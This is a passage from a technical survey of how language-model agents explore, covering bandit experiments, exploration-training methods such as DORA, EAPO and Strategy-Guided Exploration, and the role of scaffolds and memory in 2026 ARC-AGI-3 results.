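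Stronger models with more evidence still make errors of judgment. In *Dual-Scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, the published version of the paper, Kim and Hwang (2026) also ran GLoW with stronger models, and it beat all earlier methods in four of the six harder games. Their slides for the paper describe two remaining failures. In Zork I, the model preferred safe states near the start to deeper ones with uncertain outcomes. In Deephome, it solved a puzzle that opened the way to others, then went back to exploring familiar areas. They conclude that the model's value estimates work well a few steps ahead but become unreliable over longer chains of cause and effect.

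## Models exploring without an archive, and training them to do it better, 2024–2026

Intelligent Go-Explore and GLoW both store earlier states in an archive and let the model return to them. Researchers have also tested models without an archive, where the model has to use the text in its prompt to decide when to try something new. The early results were poor, and by 2026 several groups were training models to explore better.

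### How a greedy player gets stuck

The simplest test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out with a fixed but unknown probability, and a player learns only about the arm they pull. Suppose there are two arms, and each pull pays $1 with a probability of 60% for arm A and 40% for arm B. A greedy player tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far.

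There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A pays nothing on its first pull and B pays on its first. A's average is then 0. B's average will drift down towards 0.4, but it can't reach 0 because B has already paid once, so the player never tries A again. Over the next 100 pulls the player can expect $40 instead of $60. Playing for longer doesn't help, since pulling B gives no information about A.

UCB, the formula that GLoW imitates, avoids this problem by adding a bonus for rarely tried options. Suppose B has paid out 4 times in 10 pulls, A has failed on its only pull, and the bonus weight c is 1. B scores 0.4 + 0.49 = 0.89, while A scores 0 + 1.55 = 1.55, so the player goes back to A. Another standard method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible payout rate for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. A single failure is weak evidence, so A will often get a high draw.

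### GPT-4 needed its results added up

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a bandit with five arms. The best arm gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others 40%. In each round, the scaffold sent the model a description of the game and the results so far, and the model chose an arm.

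The researchers varied five features of the prompt. They described the arms as buttons or advertisements, and they did or didn't mention the need to balance exploration and exploitation. They gave the history as a raw list or as the number of pulls and average payout for each arm. They asked the model to choose one arm or to give a probability for each, with or without step-by-step reasoning. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

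With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy player. In more than 60% of 20 runs, it chose the best arm only a few times in 500 rounds. When the prompt asked for probabilities, GPT-4 tended to spread its choices almost evenly instead of settling on the best arm. The only configuration that explored satisfactorily combined GPT-4 with the hint about exploration, the summarized history and step-by-step reasoning, including a reminder at the end of the prompt to reason.

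Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran this configuration for longer, with and without the summary. The table shows the share of runs in which each player never chose the best arm in the last 100 of 200 rounds.

| | Runs | Never chose the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy player | 1,000 | 47% |
| GPT-4 with a raw list | 40 | 12% |
| GPT-4 with a summary | 40 | 3% |
| UCB | 1,000 | 2% |
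| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 0% |

The evidence that the summary helps is weaker than it looks. The two GPT-4 figures reflect five failed runs in one case and one in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time. The median run earned slightly more with the raw list. The summary was also not enough by itself. When GPT-4 had the summary but neither the hint nor any reasoning, it never chose the best arm in the second half of six out of ten runs.

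Descriptions of UCB were probably in GPT-4's training data, but applying UCB requires the number of pulls and the average payout for each arm, and a model with a raw list has to work these out. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the model might make arithmetic errors or not realize that it should add up the results. With a summary, the scaffold calculates these figures for the model, which removes both problems.

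*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested the counting separately by giving models a finished list of results for five arms and asking them to pick the arm with the highest average, which requires no exploration. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the list was long or the averages were close. The newer GPT-5-mini got every puzzle right, so it should have little need for a summary in a simple bandit, although the puzzles don't show whether it would explore well in a full game.

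### Picking the best option and suggesting new ones

In a contextual bandit, the payouts also depend on something the player sees before choosing, such as numbers on a screen. The history is much harder to summarize, because each arm no longer has a single average. Harris and Slivkins tested whether models could still pick the best arm from past results.

They compared the models with linear regression, which predicts each arm's payout as a weighted sum of the numbers. Even with two arms and two numbers, the models in the GPT-5 family did worse than regression. This comparison favors regression, because the researchers had generated the payouts from a weighted sum and didn't tell the models. But regression also did better on a second puzzle, which used written descriptions of objects and animals and had payouts that did not follow a weighted sum. Regression picked the best action only 70%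 of the time on that puzzle, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o picked it less often.

Tools and summaries helped with the numerical puzzles. GPT-4 with a Python interpreter beat GPT-5.2 on the small puzzle, but the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without the interpreter. On a puzzle with five arms and five numbers, the scaffold condensed the history and showed GPT-4o only the parts most similar to the current round. GPT-4o then chose correctly about 60% of the time, far less often than regression did.

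The models were more useful for suggesting what to try. A bandit algorithm can't test every film in a large catalog, but a model that has read about films can suggest a few good candidates for it to test. Harris and Slivkins tried this with film recommendations, titles for scientific abstracts and contrarian answers to philosophical questions. The models' suggestions were far better than baselines without a language model, such as a hand-made division of films by genre. Similarly, in the robot system RATs, a model lists possible practice tasks and a formula picks one.

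### Summaries that the model writes

*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) compared a game that needs almost no memory with one in which the player has to learn over several rounds.

In the first game, Feature World, a hidden property such as "blue" determines which objects give a reward. An efficient player tests the object that rules out the most possibilities. Each game was limited to the most tests an optimal player would need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched the optimal player or came very close. When the reward required a combination, such as a blue cube, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal, but most models did worse as the number of colors grew, and GPT-4o did no better than chance with more than seven colors.

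In the second game, Alchemy, the player uses potions to make stones more valuable. The potions' rules are hidden but stay the same over several trials, so a player who learns them should score higher in later trials. The models struggled to improve from trial to trial until the scaffold prompted them to summarize their observations at regular intervals. With these summaries, some could also relearn the rules after an unannounced change. Gemini 2.5 did best, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4o and o4-mini did worst.

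A program calculated the summary in the bandit experiments, but in Alchemy the models wrote it, so they could already work out useful lessons from their observations. The scaffold contributed the instruction to write the summary and the timing. Agents playing the long games of ARC-AGI-3 face a similar problem when compaction replaces their history with a summary.

### DORA Explorer: choosing among whole actions

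Another way to get more varied behavior is to raise the temperature, but this varies the words more than the actions. A model might write "take the lamp" instead of "pick up the lamp" and achieve exactly the same thing. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, therefore introduced a method that samples from a list of complete actions, without any training. In text games, it works as follows:

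1. The scaffold asks the model whether to explore. If the answer is no, the scaffold carries out the model's most likely action.
2. If the answer is yes, the model also picks a number λ, with lower values for more exploration.
3. The model lists 20 possible actions in a single answer. The scaffold deletes any that the agent has already tried in the same situation.
4. The scaffold scores the remaining actions and draws one at random, with better chances for higher scores.

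The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each action:

s = 0.8μ − 0.2v

Here μ is the average log-probability of the words and v is how much the log-probability varies from word to word, both rescaled so that they run from 0 to 1 across the list. An action gets a low score if the model considers it unlikely overall or if a few of its words fit badly. The chance of selection is proportional to e^(λs). An invented example shows the effect of λ:

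| Action | μ | v | Score s | Chance at λ = 1 | Chance at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the wooden door | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 51% | 92% |
| Look under the rug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 31% | 8% |
| Eat the lamp | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 19% | 1% |

In cooking games from TextWorld, Qwen-2.5 7B scored about 45% with DORA and 31% with ReAct, the strongest of the five prompting methods for that model. The other four were a plain prompt, two other forms of written reasoning and a direct instruction to explore. DORA also beat all five with three other open models, of 8, 22 and 70 billion parameters. In the Jericho games, however, every model scored higher with at least one simpler prompt than with DORA, and most scores were below 6%.

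The model already had useful information about which unusual actions made sense, but DORA's scaffold had to extract it from the word probabilities. Variety alone doesn't explain DORA's advantage, because performance fell well below that of the plain prompt when Gurjar and colleagues had the scaffold pick at random from the same kind of list. Telling the model to explore didn't reliably help either, and it lowered Qwen's score in the cooking games from 29% to 23%. Most companies that offer models only through an online interface don't provide the word probabilities DORA needs, which limits the method.

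In the five-armed bandit, Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 failed in 90% of runs, never choosing the best arm in the second half. With DORA, no run failed this way, and the model chose the best arm 70% of the time, compared with 74% for Thompson sampling and 82% for UCB. But people wrote the schedule that shifted DORA from exploration to exploitation. A fixed temperature of 1.5 also prevented the failure, and the model then chose the best arm 68% of the time.

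### Look Before You Leap: rewarding the agent for discoveries

Training a model to complete tasks can make it explore less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three text environments with no task and asked them to find out as much as possible within 100 steps. The environments were ALFWorld, a household game; ScienceWorld, which involves simple experiments; and TextCraft, a crafting game with hidden recipes.

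The researchers measured coverage, the share of listed checkpoints that the agent found. A checkpoint can be a room, an important object or something an object can do. The researchers then gave each explorer's notes to the same untrained model, Qwen3-4B, and measured whether the notes helped it complete tasks.

| Explorer | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
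| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Training on tasks reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage by about a third and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22.2% to 12.6%. Coverage fell because the agents were rewarded only for finishing the task, so they gained nothing by opening a cupboard that the task didn't involve.

Ye, Shi and colleagues therefore alternated between training the agent on tasks and training it to explore freely, using GRPO, the method SkillRL used, for both. For every five attempts at a task, the agent made one attempt at free exploration, with its coverage as the reward. In a new environment, the trained agent can first explore without a task and summarize what it found. The scaffold then adds this summary to the task prompt.

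The table shows Qwen3-4B's average success rate over the three environments.

| Training | Starts the task directly | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training more than doubled the success rate even when the agent never received a reward for completing a task. Adding it to task training raised the rate from 73.9% to 77.2% without an exploration phase and to 79.5% with one. More than half of the improvement therefore came from how the agent behaved during the task. In failed attempts, the agent with only task training repeated an action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. The agent with both kinds of training repeated an action 24.9% of the time and recovered from 20.1% of errors.

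The agent that explores first gets extra steps in the environment, so the last column doesn't compare agents given the same number of steps. Training also requires a list of everything worth finding, which determines what counts as a discovery, as the definition of a cell does in Go-Explore. Nobody can write this list for a place whose contents are unknown, but the trained agent doesn't need it.

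### Strategy-Guided Exploration: varying the plan

Reinforcement learning also struggles with hard tasks, because if none of the model's attempts succeed, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by making the attempts differ in their plans as well as their details.

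At each step of an attempt, the model writes a short strategy and then an action that follows from it. The scaffold uses a high temperature for the strategy and a lower one for the rest, so the strategies vary but the model still carries them out accurately. After a failure, the scaffold sometimes shows the model the failed strategy and asks it to criticize it and find a different one. It also sometimes shows the model a successful strategy as inspiration for new ones. GRPO then reinforces the attempts that worked.

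One task was to create a text file on a phone, which required changing the file extension in a menu. With ordinary sampling, the model proposed 16 taps at slightly different points on the file name. With varied strategies, its taps covered several parts of the dialog box, including the menu it needed.

On difficult programming problems, the untrained Qwen3-4B solved 69% of the training set at least once when it had 2,048 attempts at each. After training, with one attempt per problem, Strategy-Guided Exploration reached a success rate of 73%, compared with 64% for the best baseline. The model trained with Strategy-Guided Exploration must therefore have learned to solve some problems that the untrained model failed in all 2,048 attempts. The baselines were plain GRPO, a bonus for less predictable output, a novelty bonus, and an earlier method that also writes an abstract plan first. They all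 used the strategy prompt, so Strategy-Guided Exploration's advantage must come from the mixed temperatures and the reflection on earlier strategies.

The gains carried over to tasks that the models had not practiced:

| Success rate on new tasks | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone control (AndroidWorld) | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
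| Household tasks | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Calling apps (AppWorld) | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The scaffold shows the model earlier strategies only during training, so this part of the improvement is now in the weights. But the model needs some ability to begin with. With this method, the success rate of a 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3 stayed close to zero, presumably because the model couldn't come up with useful strategies or follow them.

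### Exploration-aware policy optimization: learning when to explore

Agents can explore too much, wasting steps on things they already understand. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, first tried telling trained agents to test alternatives whenever a situation was unfamiliar. On AndroidWorld, this instruction lowered the score in 8 of 12 combinations of training method and model size. Their method, exploration-aware policy optimization (EAPO), trains the agent to judge when exploration is worthwhile.

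In the first stage, the agent learns to undo an action, for instance by pressing "back" on a phone. A stronger model suggests ways to return to the previous screen, the scaffold keeps those that work, and the agent learns to imitate them. The agent needs this skill because real apps can't restore saved states, as the emulator did for Go-Explore.

In the second stage, the agent writes three things at each step: what it wants to find out, a memory of what it has learned, and its next action. The scaffold copies the first two into the next prompt. The agent receives a reward for completing the task, a small one for using the right format, and one for useful exploration:

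R = max[ q(e, m), γ² q(e, m + s′) ]

In this formula, e is the agent's exploration plan, m is its memory, and s′ is the new screen its action leads to. The function q is a learned estimate of how well a plan and memory fit with success from the current state. The discount γ is below 1, and it is squared because looking at something and then using the information takes two steps. Suppose γ is 0.9 and q is 0.50 with the current memory. If the new screen would raise q to 0.70, the second term is 0.81 × 0.70 = 0.57, which is above 0.50, so looking increases the reward. If the new screen would raise q only to 0.60, the second term is 0.49, which is below 0.50, so looking adds nothing.

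EAPO also changes which actions GRPO compares. An exploratory tap earns less reward than the final tap that completes a task, so comparing the two directly would teach the agent to stop exploring. EAPO compares actions only if the agent took them on the same screen and had visited that screen equally often. Without this rule, exploration and performance rose at first and then collapsed.

With a model of 8 billion parameters, EAPO reached 82.1% on AndroidWorld, compared with 61.8% for the best of four other training methods. It beat the best of them by 8.7 points on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, and by about 15 points or more on ALFWorld and WebShop. The agent took up to ten more steps per task on average. Some of the gain may come from teaching the model to go back, since the ablations removed only the exploration reward, the comparison rule and the format reward.

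Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. Plain GRPO reached 94.4% on ALFWorld in one of Ye, Shi and colleagues' experiments but 46.1% in Hua and colleagues'. Only the comparisons within each paper are evidence of how much exploration training helps.

### Harness-Zero: moving a scaffold's habits into the weights

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave as if a specialized scaffold were still there after it had been removed. The tasks involved spreadsheets, AppWorld's simulated apps, and working out which ingredients could produce a given molecule.

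First, an automated process analyzes repeated failures to improve a scaffold for each kind of task. It might add a tool for checking molecules, a rule that blocks a risky edit, or a note on how to inspect a spreadsheet. The researchers then turn the scaffold into a private guide for a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which acts as a reviewer.

The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, works on training tasks with only a basic command-line tool. The reviewer checks each response before it takes effect, and either accepts it or makes the smallest correction the guide calls for. If Qwen is about to finish without checking a spreadsheet, for example, the reviewer can replace that response with code that reopens the file. Qwen then learns to imitate the accepted and corrected responses. After training, the researchers remove the reviewer, the guide and the specialized scaffold.

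| Success rate | Qwen, basic tool | Qwen, specialized scaffold | Trained Qwen, basic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| AppWorld | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model scored 2.6 points higher on average without the specialized scaffold than the original model did with it. That difference is small for single runs on 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 app scenarios and 100 chemistry tasks, but both averages are far above the original 23.3%. The trained model also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

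The chemistry results suggest that Qwen improved because of the reviewer's guide, not simply by imitating a stronger model. Its success rate was 30% when the reviewer had the guide, 15% when the reviewer had the correct answers, and 11% when the reviewer had no guide. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions left it at 12%. The scaffold's procedures were therefore useful training material, even though the scaffold was no longer present.

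Ye, Lu and colleagues also looked for 28 behaviors that Qwen had shown only with the specialized scaffold. On average, the trained model showed them in 82.3% of the cases where the scaffold had produced them. Many of these behaviors involve gathering information. The model inspected a workbook before editing it in all 32 relevant cases, but it retrieved every page of a long list in only 21 of 53. Knowledge of chemical reactions was harder to transfer than such procedures. The method also can't easily replace functions such as managing the model's context, since these aren't actions the model can imitate.

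### State2State: a case for random exploration

A model's knowledge can also narrow what it explores. In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used random actions to collect a wide range of situations as practice goals, because they expected a language model to head for situations that resemble human tasks and miss others that the environment allows. Random actions also take much less compute, since they need no model calls.

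The explorer picks random valid actions for hundreds of steps, and the scaffold records the observations. The scaffold removes error messages and limits repetition, then replays the route to each remaining observation three times and keeps only those it reaches every time. Each one becomes a practice goal. For example, if the explorer once ended up with a thermometer in a cup of water, the agent has to reproduce that situation from the same starting point. Its reward is 1 if the final observation matches and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write a task or a test. After this stage, the agent trains on ordinary tasks.

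With Qwen3-4B in ScienceWorld, the choice of explorer affected the final success rate as follows:

| | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task training only | 51.0% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Practice goals from a language model | 54.8% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Practice goals from random actions | 59.8% | 51.3% | 55.5% |

Lei and colleagues attribute the advantage of random actions to the greater depth and variety of the states they reached. With 800 test tasks, the average gap of 2.9 points between the two explorers could be chance, and nearly all of it comes from the familiar kinds of task. A cautious conclusion is that the language model, Qwen-Plus, explored no better than random actions, despite its higher cost.

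The random explorer also had some human guidance. In ScienceWorld, the researchers set its probabilities to favor movement and observation early in an episode and experiments later.

Random actions failed completely in Intelligent Go-Explore's cooking game, where the agent had to complete one long recipe. In State2State, by contrast, almost any reproducible situation can serve as a practice goal, even one reached by mistake. A model's judgment of what is promising helps when most action sequences make no progress, but it can hinder exploration when the aim is to collect many different outcomes.

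### What the weights lacked and what training added

Some weaknesses in exploration were limits of particular models rather than of language models in general. GPT-5-mini could add up a list of results without help, which GPT-4 couldn't do reliably. Small open models explored little when they had no task, and training on tasks made them explore even less, but Claude Opus 4.5 found almost 90% of the checkpoints without Ye, Shi and colleagues' exploration training. GPT-5.2 still struggled to pick the best action from complicated numerical results.

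The models already had other abilities in their weights but didn't use them reliably. They could summarize what they had learned in Alchemy, suggest good candidates from a large set, and recognize sensible but less obvious actions. A program had to request the summary or the list at the right time and then use the answer.

Training has made some of this prompting unnecessary, because agents learned to search more widely, try different plans, go back after a mistake and check before acting. But an agent can't learn from training which drawer is empty in a house it has never entered, so it still has to find this out and record it outside its weights.

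## Unfamiliar games show what a scaffold adds to a fixed model, 2026

Minecraft, NetHack and Zork I all have guides on the internet, so an agent that plays them well may be recalling part of what it seems to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on reasoning tests, set up its own game studio to avoid this problem. The studio made ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026. Developers soon ran the same models on these games with very different scaffolds, and some models scored near zero with one scaffold and near the maximum with another.

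### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the clearest sign of progress is the start of a new level. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

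*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games. In tu93, the player must reach a tile in a maze while disarming turrets. In g50t, the player can "rewind", which creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path. To solve the later levels, the player must plan several paths so that the ghosts hold switches open at the right moments.

The foundation tells models only that they are playing a game and should try to win, so the agent has to work out its own goal. In Voyager and Intelligent Go-Explore, people wrote a goal into the prompts.

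The designers also removed most of the clues that a model could take from its training data. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures such as keys, and they don't use conventions such as green for "go". Each game has to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, and its public name is a four-character code unrelated to its content. The foundation required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although tutorial levels can be easier. Random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 attempts.

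This makes recall less useful but doesn't rule it out. A model still knows how mazes and switches usually work and how to write a search program. Later models may also have seen the public games during training. The foundation suspects that its earlier tests also ended up in training data, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colors in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention the code.

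For this reason the foundation keeps most of the games secret. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models through their online interfaces, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier, and the private ones rely on largely different mechanics, so scores on the sets aren't comparable. To show that a high public score can mean very little, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

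### Scoring an agent against people

The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each completed level, it is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. The formula printed in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum, and Fox and colleagues use the version above.

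Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. The table shows an invented game in which the agent completes four of six levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 115% (144% before the cap) | 3 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
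| 5 | 45 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | not completed | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.51 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores 36% for the game. The weighted share of completed levels limits the score, so the agent could not have scored more than 10/21, or 48%, however fast it was. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A typical person scores well below 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the upper median only among those who finished it, for example the third best of five. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

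Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for an hour or test a thousand moves in a simulation it has written without losing any points. The score therefore rewards agents that learn a lot from each move and favors scaffolds that let the model compute between moves.

### Near zero in March, except with the right scaffold

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private set, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The next releases did not beat Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

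Simpler agents had already made some progress on a preview version in 2025. The winner of a competition on three hidden games scored 12.58% with an image network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, with 6.71%, built a map of the frames it had seen and the moves between them, somewhat like Go-Explore's archive. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. These scores come from different games, so they don't show that such agents would have beaten the language models of March 2026.

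The foundation had also hired researchers to build scaffolds for the benchmark. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search the history of its moves. On a variant of a public game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another public game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

The foundation concludes that the model could read the grids well enough and that a scaffold's success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. The TR87 result supports the first conclusion much better than the second. The researchers had designed their scaffolds for three other games, without access to the rest of the public set, so 97.1% on TR87 looks like successful transfer, although the BP35 result shows that the transfer had limits.

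Those limits also depended on the model. The Duke team later ran Anthropic's Fable 5 with a similar scaffold, PRO-LONG, and a larger action budget. Counting the better of up to two runs per game, it averaged 97.4% on the public set. That is a total shortfall of 65 percentage points across 25 games, so Fable 5 must have scored at least 35% on BP35. That game accounted for $298 of the roughly $1,750 the runs cost.

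### Retained reasoning and compaction

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set and 13.3% on the public set. It attributed much of the poor performance to how the foundation's scaffold handled the model's memory.

Models like Sol write private reasoning before they answer. The scaffold deleted this reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame takes 4,096 characters, so the conversation had room for about 42 frames at most.

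OpenAI changed both through its own interface. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. Compaction replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary that loses detail but keeps the main lessons. With both settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public set and wrote about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports only their combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

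Neither setting contains advice about where to explore. Neither describes the games or includes a rule for choosing a promising object, like Go-Explore's rule for choosing a cell. The settings supply memory, but not a goal or judgment.

But that memory also depends on judgment, because with compaction a model decides which facts belong in the summary. If the summary omits that a blue tile reset the level, the agent may step on it again. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so Sol had already learned to work under these conditions. Part of the 25-point gain may therefore come from restoring something Sol was trained to use.

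### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it with two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter instead uses the developer's own memory features, which for this model are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores and costs on the semi-private set at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

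| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard scaffold | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

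With the adapter, Astra did better at every setting and cost less to run. At maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard scaffold at maximum effort.

With reasoning effort set to none, the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should have been little or no private reasoning to retain at that setting, so most of the gain presumably came from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation.

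Oddly, Astra also did twice as well in the standard scaffold with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard scaffold carries forward. At low effort, some of that thinking would be private and lost before the next move. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, and nobody has tested this idea.

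The weights clearly mattered too, although Constantin credits only the scaffold in the headline. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public set in July, while Astra scored 98.6% on the harder set at the same reasoning effort. Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the two models used different scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set and Astra scored 62.7%.

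### Results at the end of the year

By mid-November, a newer version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The foundation released its results for the year on December 4, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores:

| | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
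| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal doesn't name the set of games, but it is probably the semi-private one, because the foundation keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. The adapter added about 30 points to Astra's score and 48 to Gemini's. Fable 5.2 led with the standard scaffold, but the highest score overall was Astra's 100% with the adapter.

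Scores this close to 100% reveal little about differences between scaffolds or models. Models can still improve with the standard scaffold, but mainly by taking better notes for themselves. Most of the detailed evidence about what scaffolds contribute therefore comes from weaker models on the public games.

### A complete record and the means to search it

Fox and colleagues' paper on PRO-LONG has the clearest test of memory. Their scaffold writes every move, the plan behind it and the resulting grid to a log file, without selecting or summarizing anything. The prompt is only about 30 lines long. The model decides what to look for in the log and searches it with text search or Python code.

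The comparison agent had the same tools and could write its own notes, but had no log. On the public set, with a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 gained similar amounts.

When Fox and colleagues removed tools from the agent with the log, GPT-5.5's score fell:

| Agent with GPT-5.5 | Public score |
|---|---|
| No log, all tools | 24.0% |
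| Log, file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log, all tools, including writing files | 41.2% |

A complete log helped little until the model could analyze it with code. An agent that could only read files did no better than one without a log. A log can run to more than 300,000 lines, far more than a model can read before each move. Adding Python raised the score by 11 points because the model could write programs to search the log, for example to find every move that had changed the score.

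The model's own notes mattered much less once it had the log. When the researchers deleted the agent's files after every call to the model, the agent with the log scored about the same (40.7%, down from 41.2%), while the agent without it fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. Giving the model less room for its current conversation also didn't hurt the agent with the log, but the agent without it got steadily worse.

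The log helped most in games where the current picture doesn't show everything that matters. In m0r0, the agent moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 with the log scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without it. Although the prompt didn't require it, the agent with the log wrote a program that predicted the effect of each move, then used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. In games where the current picture shows most of what the player needs, the agent did well both with and without the log.

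NetHack shows the same pattern over time. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play the same dungeon five times in a row and kept the log between attempts. Each attempt's score estimates a human player's chance of winning from the point the agent reached. The log made only a modest difference in the first attempt, when it contained no earlier games. After five attempts, the best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

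PRO-LONG's log contains no judgments about what to explore, so these gains are good evidence that memory was a bottleneck. The gains also depended on the model being able to write useful programs. Results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log, but 60.1% when counting only the best of its five runs on each game, so it didn't explore reliably even with a complete record.

### Strategies that people wrote

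Other scaffolds contain instructions about how to play. The most successful is Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues present in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They compare it to the way physicists work. Schema has the model decide which objects and properties matter, write the rules of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against past moves and plan its moves inside that program.

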